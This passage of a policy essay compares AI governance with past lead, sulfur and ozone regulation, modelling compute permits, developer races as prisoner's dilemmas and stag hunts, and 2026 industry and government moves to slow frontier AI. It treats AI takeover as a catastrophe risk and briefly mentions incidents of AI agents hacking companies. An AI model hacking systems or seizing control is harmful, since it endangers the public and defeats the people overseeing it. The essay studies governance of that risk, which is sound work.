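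House paint is a clearer case of delay despite a substitute. Europeans evidently had other paints to use after their early bans on lead paint. The first US federal law, in 1971, only restricted lead paint in housing that the federal government built or supported, and a nationwide ban on its use in homes did not take effect until 1978. Wilson's account suggests that the US acted later because the American victims were mostly small children, who could not organize. The European bans were meant to protect painters, who knew they were at risk and could organize through their occupation.

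### What would replace frontier AI

Unleaded gasoline moves a car just as well as leaded gasoline. A safe substitute for frontier AI is harder to find, because the general ability that could make it dangerous also makes it valuable. A narrow system that reads X-rays or predicts protein shapes can deliver some of the medical benefits without being able to take over a company's computers. But it can't do most of the jobs that businesses buy general-purpose agents to do.

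Slower development would be easier to accept than giving up frontier AI, because people could use this year's model in place of next year's. Under Paul Christiano's proposal that companies stop improving their training algorithms, for example, people could keep using the models they already have and would give up improvements they have not yet seen.

Those improvements could be very valuable. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* lists health care, drug discovery and public services among the areas where AI could bring large benefits. Let b be the number of lives that more advanced AI would save each year, t the length of a delay in years, H the number of people a catastrophe would kill, and Δp the amount by which the delay lowers the chance of that catastrophe. Counting only lives, the delay is worthwhile if

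Δp × H > t × b

Suppose more advanced AI would save a million lives a year and a takeover would kill all 8 billion people. A one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a takeover by more than 1 in 8,000. If AI would save 10 million lives a year, the delay must lower the chance by more than 1 in 800. Christiano thinks the risk over the next year is closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent. If it is 10 percent, a delay that removed one eightieth of it would break even, assuming AI would save 10 million lives a year.

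Someone who puts the total risk at one in a million should reject the delay, since no delay can remove more risk than there is. The calculation also assumes that people would use the extra time to make AI safer and that a less careful developer would not take the lead. If either assumption fails, Δp could be zero or negative, and the patients would have died without any reduction in risk. For people who take the risk seriously, the main question is how much a delay would reduce it.

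### Who would lose, and who might gain

Action on lead came late even though its benefits exceeded its costs, and AI companies have far more at stake than Ethyl did. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) estimates that a company would need tens of billions of dollars' worth of processors to compete with the industry's leaders, plus billions more each year to run them. Christoph calls the industry's capital spending a record and cites an International Energy Agency projection that data centers' electricity use will rise from 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 to 945 in 2030, about as much as Japan uses.

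The owners of this equipment are easy to identify and have strong reasons to organize, but almost everyone would share the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe. The patients who might die during a delay are scattered too, and most don't know they are in that group. Wilson's account therefore predicts that the companies' losses will get more attention in Washington than the lives of either group.

How much AI companies would lose depends on the rule. Under a limit on training new frontier models, they could still use their processors to run existing ones, so most of the hardware would keep earning money. Investors who had paid for rapid growth would still lose a great deal. A limit on how much people use AI would hurt the companies' current business much more.

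Some AI companies might gain from strict rules, as the refiners who had invested early did. A developer that already pays for strong security and outside evaluation would benefit if its rivals had to do the same. The comparison is imperfect because many small refineries could not afford the equipment for making unleaded gasoline, whereas safety testing costs little next to a frontier company's processors, so wealthy rivals could catch up quickly. A cap on training would also restrict the leading companies, however careful they are. These companies have an incentive to support rules that require what they already do, so their support for such rules is weak evidence that they would accept a real limit.

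Critics of AI regulation object that strict rules protect incumbents. The danger is real if the government hands out permits according to past use, a method called grandfathering. Bornstein and Bedi write it as

A = γ × H

where A is a company's allocation, H here stands for its past emissions, and γ is a fraction that shrinks over time. Apply the same rule to computing power, with γ = 0.9. A company that used 100 units receives 90 permits, and a new company receives none and must buy them from a competitor. Like the makers of ozone-destroying chemicals, the incumbent could profit from the scarcity that the rule creates.

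Auctions would treat new companies more fairly than free permits would, and Christoph wants to spend part of the proceeds on auditing AI in countries that lack the means. But free permits could win over the incumbents, and they were a large part of what made the sulfur law politically possible. A government may have to choose between a rule that is fair to newcomers and one that the industry will tolerate. It can at least spare small companies by regulating only training runs above a certain size.

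### Permits for computing power

Christoph proposes a market much like the one for sulfur dioxide. A regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes and cap the total computing power available for them. Developers would need a permit for each unit of computing power and could trade permits. Computing power is a good unit to trade because cloud companies already meter and bill for it, so a regulator could check its use much as the EPA checks smokestack emissions.

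A developer with better safeguards would need fewer permits. If C is the computing power a training run uses and m is a risk multiplier set by independent evaluators, then

permits needed = m × C

With 100 permits, a developer whose multiplier is 0.5 could use 200 units of computing power, and one whose multiplier is 2 could use only 50. This would reward safety but also make the cap depend on the evaluators' judgment. If evaluators gave a multiplier of 0.5 to a developer who deserved 2, that developer could train with four times as much computing power as it should. Nobody can yet measure the risk from an AI system precisely enough to rule out such mistakes.

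Bornstein and Bedi instead want permits to reduce pollution and help smaller companies compete. Their permits would cover the computing power that companies use to run finished models. They argue that limits encourage efficiency, citing DeepSeek, a Chinese company that found ways to make its models much cheaper to train and run while its access to advanced chips was restricted.

Permits may work less well for preventing an AI catastrophe than for reducing sulfur pollution. A power plant that produces the same electricity with less sulfur does less harm, but an equally capable model trained with less computing power may be just as dangerous. A cap on computing power would give companies a stronger reason to improve their training algorithms, which Christiano wants them to stop doing.

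Christoph concedes that "compute is not harm". The problem goes beyond imprecise measurement, because the risk may not add up unit by unit. Two tons of sulfur dioxide do about twice as much damage as one, apart from differences in where they land. Suppose instead that AI becomes dangerous only when a single training run uses at least 5 units of computing power. Ten developers have one permit each, and one of them buys five more:

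| | Before trading | After trading |
|---|---|---|
| Total computing power | 10 units | 10 units |
| Largest possible training run | 1 unit | 6 units |
| Dangerous training runs possible | 0 | 1 |

The total stays within the cap, but trading has created the danger the cap was supposed to prevent. Developers would have a strong incentive to make this trade if the most capable model earns the most money. Saving permits for later years would cause a similar problem. Utilities that saved sulfur allowances cut pollution sooner, but a developer that saved one permit a year for five years could use all five in one dangerous run.

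Under other assumptions, trading would make people safer. If each developer independently had a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster, whatever the size of its model, the chance that at least one of ten would do so is

1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 9.6%

and a market that concentrated the permits in two companies would reduce this to about 2 percent. A regulator would need to know which kind of danger it faced before deciding whether to allow trading, whereas for sulfur the location of the plants changed the total health damage by only about 2 percent.

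Enforcement would also be harder. Christoph suggests random audits with escalating penalties. If an audit catches a violation with probability q, the penalty F deters a company that would gain g only if

q × F > g

If a developer expects to make $1 billion from an illegal training run and has a 10 percent chance of getting caught, the penalty must exceed $10 billion to deter it. Power plants in the acid rain program had continuous monitors, so violations were almost certain to be caught, and a fine of $2,000 a ton was enough to deter them when allowances sold for $66 a ton. AI developers might split a large training run into pieces to stay below the regulator's threshold. Christoph also worries that governments could use the monitoring to spy on private companies.

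Bornstein and Bedi mention a different way to make companies pay for risk. A developer would leave a deposit with the government and get it back with interest if its model caused no safety problems for a set period. This could discourage ordinary accidents, but it would do less to prevent a takeover, because there might be no government left afterward to keep the deposit.

A limit on the size of any single training run would avoid the worst problem with trading if nobody could buy the right to exceed it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists ways to enforce such limits, including physically restricting how many chips can work together and requiring several parties to approve a risky run. Developers could still trade permits for smaller runs. The limit would have to fall as algorithms improved, and Congress would have to let the regulator lower it, which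 it never let the EPA do with the sulfur cap.

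## How many governments and firms have to act

People often explain timely action by saying that few actors had to agree, and the number needed differs greatly from one problem to another. A country that takes lead out of its gasoline protects its own children whatever its neighbors do. If Congress limited the size of training runs, the limit would bind developers in the United States but not those in China, and an AI takeover that began in one country could spread to all the others.

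### Barrett's classification

The economist Scott Barrett sorted such problems in *Why Cooperate?* (2007), a book about global public goods, which are benefits that reach every country whether or not it helped pay for them. He asked whose effort determines how much of a good the world gets. AI Impacts (2016) reproduces his five categories:

| Category | Supply depends on | Example | Hard to enforce? |
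|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | The largest effort by one country or group | Asteroid defense | Not normally |
| Weakest link | The smallest effort by any country | Eradicating a disease | Usually |
| Aggregate effort | The total effort of all countries | Slowing climate change | Yes |
| Mutual restraint | Countries not doing something | Not using nuclear weapons | Yes |
| Coordination | Countries doing the same thing | Standards for measuring time | No |

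Suppose three countries make efforts of 10, 4 and 0. The world gets 10 if only the largest effort counts, 14 if efforts add up, and 0 if only the smallest counts.

In *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, published in Resources, Barrett imagines learning that a massive asteroid will hit Earth in 25 years. He is confident that someone would pay to deflect it, because a single country would gain even if it did so alone. Smallpox eradication was different because failure in one country could have left every country at risk. The last naturally occurring case was in Somalia in 1977, and Barrett doubts that eradication would succeed today, because Somalia's government collapsed in 1991.

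One country can also ruin mutual restraint, but its incentives differ from those in disease eradication. The last country with a powerful weapon may gain most by keeping it, even though it would gain from eliminating a disease that every other country had already eliminated.

The asteroid search is a single-best-effort good, meaning that one country can supply it for everyone, and the United States has supplied nearly all of it. In a review of Barrett's book, Anomaly (2009) points out that even these goods tend to be undersupplied, because each capable government would rather another paid. NASA's long delay over its space telescope fits this, although competition from NASA's other projects explains it at least as well.

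Most of the benefit of removing lead from gasoline stays in the country that does it, so it is barely a global public good. Algeria's use of leaded gasoline did not undo other countries' progress, and the UN campaign could persuade governments one at a time. Acid rain required more cooperation, since New York could not save its lakes while Ohio's power plants kept polluting. But Congress could require Ohio's plants to cut their emissions, and Canada's was the only foreign government that mattered much.

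None of the three cases required rival powers to hold back together. The ozone treaty came closer to requiring this. According to Anomaly, Barrett credits its success to trade sanctions that took effect, once enough countries had signed, against those that refused to comply. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change applied only to the 38 wealthiest countries and left more than 150 free to benefit without contributing. Anomaly objects that this doesn't explain why governments wrote such different treaties, and points to the cheap substitutes for ozone-destroying chemicals. Both explanations could be right, since governments are more willing to accept sanctions when complying is cheap.

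Nuclear weapons are the best evidence that rivals can restrain themselves without a world government. AI Impacts notes that no country has used one in war since 1945, even when doing so would have given it a military advantage. But everyone would notice a nuclear attack at once, whereas a developer can train a dangerous model without telling anyone.

### Why a company might ask for a rule

Companies in one country can face the same problem as rival states, except that a government can compel them all to act. Suppose a pottery makes a crate of plates for £100 and sells it for £103. Safer working conditions would add £4 to the cost, so a pottery that improves conditions alone loses £1 on every crate. If the law requires every pottery to improve them, they can all raise the price to about £107 and keep their £3 profit on each crate, though they may sell fewer plates.

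Needleman and Gee illustrate this with Josiah Wedgwood, an English manufacturer who worried about lead poisoning in his potteries and about less scrupulous competitors. By their account, he asked the government to extend the Factories Act of 1833 from textile mills to potteries to give him a "level playing field". Other manufacturers objected, and he had to wait some 30 years, until 1867.

The dates don't quite work, because the famous Josiah Wedgwood died in 1795, so a request made after 1833 must have come from a descendant or from the firm. The best-documented request is a petition from 26 Staffordshire companies, including Josiah Wedgwood & Sons, which Marx dates to early 1863 in *Capital Volume One*. It was probably slightly older, because according to the UK Parliament record of an 1864 debate, it urged the government to appoint the commission that reported in 1863. In June 1864, The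 Spectator reported that a bill had passed its second reading in Parliament without a formal vote. These petitioners therefore waited only a few years, although the potteries had escaped rules that already applied to textile mills for roughly thirty years.

Their argument was still the one Needleman and Gee describe. The manufacturers said the work stunted children's growth and that they could not prevent this "by any scheme of agreement between the manufacturers", because only some employers would join. About 11,000 children and young people worked in the potteries. Many had started at age eight, and some of the boys carried plates to and from tubs of lead glaze.

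Members of Parliament who spoke for the manufacturers wanted to ban the employment of children under ten, but opposed the bill's plan for younger workers to split their time between the factory and school.

Marx also describes a voluntary agreement that went wrong. When cotton became expensive, mill owners in Blackburn agreed to shorten working hours until about the end of November 1871. The wealthier owners used the fall in production to expand at the expense of the small owners, who then urged their workers to campaign for a nine-hour day and promised to contribute money.

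In July 2026, AI workers made an argument like the potters'. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). They thought "intense competitive pressure" prevented any company from slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

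### When two developers race

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to race or hold back. If they make the same choice, they share the market and earn 6 each. If only one races, it earns 10 and the other earns 1. Each developer that races also imposes an expected loss on both of them:

d = chance of a catastrophe × what a developer would lose in it

The table gives A's payoff first and B's second:

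| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 6, 6 | 1 − d, 10 − d |
| **A races** | 10 − d, 1 − d | 6 − 2d, 6 − 2d |

If d is 2, A gets 8 by racing and 6 by holding back when B holds back. When B races, A gets 2 by racing and −1 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B, so both race and get 2 each. Each would get 6 if neither raced, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

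The result changes as the danger grows. If the rival holds back, racing is the better choice only when 10 − d is more than 6, so d must be below 4. If the rival races, racing is the better choice only when 6 − 2d is more than 1 − d, so d must be below 5.

| Expected loss d | What each developer does |
|---|---|
| Between 0 and 4 | Races, whatever the other does |
| Between 4 and 5 | Does whatever it expects the other to do |
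| Above 5 | Holds back, whatever the other does |

When d is between 4 and 5, the developers need trust more than punishment. At 4.5, for example, each should hold back if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. This is a stag hunt, named for hunters who must work together to catch a stag. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt.

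The payoffs above are invented, but Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, found a similar pattern in a more detailed model. Two firms continually choose how fast to improve their AI while safety advances at a fixed rate. When the more capable firm's AI gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. An outcome is an equilibrium if neither firm gains by changing course alone. When the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium but lasting restraint is not. At moderate risk both are equilibria, and at high risk only restraint is.

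Their formulas also show when firms would prefer to slow down together. In the simplest version, the risk jumps to a constant rate λ as soon as AI gets ahead of safety. Let g be the speed of safety progress as a share of the fastest possible AI progress, and let G be the rate at which profits grow if both firms race. Pacing together is at least as profitable as racing together if

λ ≥ (1 − g) × G

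If profits would grow 20 percent a year and safety moves at half speed, the firms in this model prefer to slow down when the risk is at least 10 percent a year, roughly what Christiano expects over the next year. If profits would double every year, they prefer to slow down only when the risk is at least about 35 percent a year. Because these firms care only about their own profits, everyone else would want them to slow down at a much lower risk.

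*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game with a similar threshold. Two players who always play safe earn 59 each. Two who always play unsafe earn 68 each, multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. When the risk of disaster is below about 13 percent, there is no dilemma, because both players prefer racing to both playing safe.

### Belief, penalties and verification

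The race can end if both developers raise their estimates of d, but it may continue if only one does. Suppose A thinks d is 6 and B thinks it is 2. A holds back and B races, expecting to earn 8. Christiano's warnings could therefore persuade one company to slow down but leave the danger almost unchanged if a less worried rival is close behind.

A government can also penalize racing. When d is 2, a developer's payoff from racing is 2 higher than from holding back if its rival holds back, and 3 higher if its rival races. An expected penalty above 3 makes holding back the better choice in both cases.

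There is no world government to impose such a penalty on countries. Barrett (1999) writes that in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, "decentralization is fatal to the collective good". Two countries that deal with each other repeatedly can each hold back for as long as the other does and stop if it doesn't, but each must be able to verify what the other is doing.

Suppose the two developers choose again every three months, and each values the next quarter's earnings at 80 percent of this quarter's. If one discovers that the other has been racing, it will race from then on. With d at 2, a cheater gains 2 per quarter until its rival finds out, and loses 4 per quarter afterward. If discovery takes k quarters, holding back pays only if

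0.8^k > 1/3

This is true for four quarters (0.410) but not for five (0.328). The example leaves out the possibility that a year's head start could give the cheater a permanent lead, which would make cheating more tempting. Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their most capable models until release, because a cheater can get further ahead before its rival responds. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI could help with this, but only if rivals trust their reports.

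*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) is more pessimistic about states. It measures a country's security as its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ is a measure of rivalry. A country that pauses alone becomes less secure, so the paper concludes that both will cut safety to the minimum. But if ψ is 1, two countries with capabilities of 10 each are as secure as two with 5 each. Each could slow down without losing security if it were sure the other was doing the same. The formula also leaves out the damage a catastrophe would do to the country that caused it, and that damage is what makes restraint possible in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

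### What companies did in 2026

Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest AI companies endorsed slower development within nine hours on September 12, 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for companies to "pace the frontier". Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reported that Altman promised to match Anthropic on outside evaluators. Conditional cooperation might begin this way, but giving evaluators access is a much smaller concession than delaying a model. ABC News (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, warned that putting the agreement into practice would be harder.

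Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. He doubted that the industry should regulate itself. If every company froze its capabilities where they stood, the leader would keep its lead. His objection is weaker against the pacing Fudenberg and Koh describe, where the trailing firm keeps racing until it catches up and the leader may have to wait.

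Amodei wanted a US antitrust waiver so that companies could coordinate, while Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. Within days, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI for allegedly agreeing to slow AI. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements. There is good reason for antitrust law to treat agreements among competitors to produce less as suspect, because cartels raise prices the same way. The Blackburn mill owners' agreement had such an effect on their smaller rivals.

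*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse and proposes another structure for safety talks. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A law requiring every company to slow down would avoid much of this problem, because the companies would be obeying the government rather than a private agreement.

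OpenAI and Anthropic have acted together on a smaller matter. Their models found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects private messages and payments, and the companies told the US government. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on December 5, they said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

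The two rivals did show restraint, but it was easy for them. Publishing a way to break encryption would harm a company's own customers and alarm its government, so each company had strong reasons to keep the findings secret even if the other published them. The companies did not announce a pause in the research, although *The New York Times* had reported that the National Security Agency asked for one. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser warns that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, 2026).

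### What governments have proposed

Some American lawmakers want binding rules. In September, the sponsors of the three strongest state laws on frontier AI called recent incidents, including AI agents hacking companies, a warning shot (*A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026)). That month Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). Neither ban has become law. Either could end a race among American companies, as the potters' law ended competition over children's working hours. But Congress can't stop a Chinese company from training a model in China.

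In October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that preventing misuse is one aim. But the controls would limit what leaves China, not how fast its companies improve their models, so they would not slow an AI race. They would also exempt technology that is already public and simplify licensing for open-source exports.

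How long the United States could slow down alone depends on its lead. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), calculates that the best model anyone can download, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, is about three months behind the best closed models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) found a larger gap in hacking ability. If the leaders advance at a fraction s of their normal speed and their pursuers don't slow down, a gap of m months lasts for

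m / (1 − s)

months. At half speed, a three-month lead would last six months and a 6.5-month lead would last 13. These estimates may be too low, because some pursuers learn from the leaders' models. Willison (2026) quotes Amodei's call for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation", which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If Chinese companies depend on this, slower progress in the United States would slow them too.

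### Are there few enough actors?

Optimists can point out that only a handful of companies build the most capable models. If each member of an agreement has an independent 95 percent chance of keeping it, the chance that all of them do is

0.95^n

or 81 percent with four members and 36 percent with twenty. The chips are concentrated too, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* gives this as a reason why governments could control who trains large models. A few countries that make essential parts of the supply chain could deny chips to a developer that refused to join, much as the ozone treaty used trade.

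If other companies are only months behind the frontier, however, counting only those at the frontier understates how many have to act. An agreement among four leaders would soon have to include the companies behind them, and nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it. Chip controls would also become less effective as algorithms improved and China made more of its own chips, though they could still allow more time to make AI safer.

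Safety rules also benefit the country that adopts them. Preventing incidents like the attack on Hugging Face protects its businesses whatever other countries do, much as removing lead from gasoline protects its children. This is a strong argument for rules on testing and security even without a treaty. It doesn't apply to an AI takeover, which could begin wherever the rules are weakest.

Countries have sometimes agreed to restraint before a disaster. The Option Space cites the treaties on Antarctica and outer space, but expects an AI agreement to be harder because of domestic competition and because governments increasingly treat AI as a matter of national security. Another difference is that no country's economy depended on Antarctica when its treaty was signed in 1959.

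### What one actor can do alone

AI Impacts classifies technical research on AI safety as a single-best-effort good, like asteroid defense. One laboratory can discover a better way to train a model, and every developer can use it. The comparison is only partly right, because one country can protect everyone by deflecting an asteroid, while a training method protects people only from the models whose developers adopt it. A cheap method that also makes a product more reliable should spread without any law, but an expensive one that makes a model less capable would put its first users at a disadvantage, as safer working conditions did for the potters.

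A single well-funded institute could monitor AI by testing every downloadable model and publishing the results for the whole world. To test closed models, it would need the owner's consent or a government that could compel access.

Security is closer to a weakest-link good, which is how Barrett classifies the protection of nuclear materials. If five companies have equally dangerous models, a thief needs to steal only one, so excellent security at four of them may achieve little.

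One government could also pay to develop tools for verifying an agreement, which is much of what *Pacing the Frontier* requested. MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) quotes its call for an international effort to build "technical and governance tools". Such tools could help a country discover sooner that its rival is cheating, but it would still need the rival's permission to use them in the rival's data centers. Faster safety research would help too, since it makes pacing an equilibrium under a wider range of conditions in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances at almost the maximum speed of AI progress.
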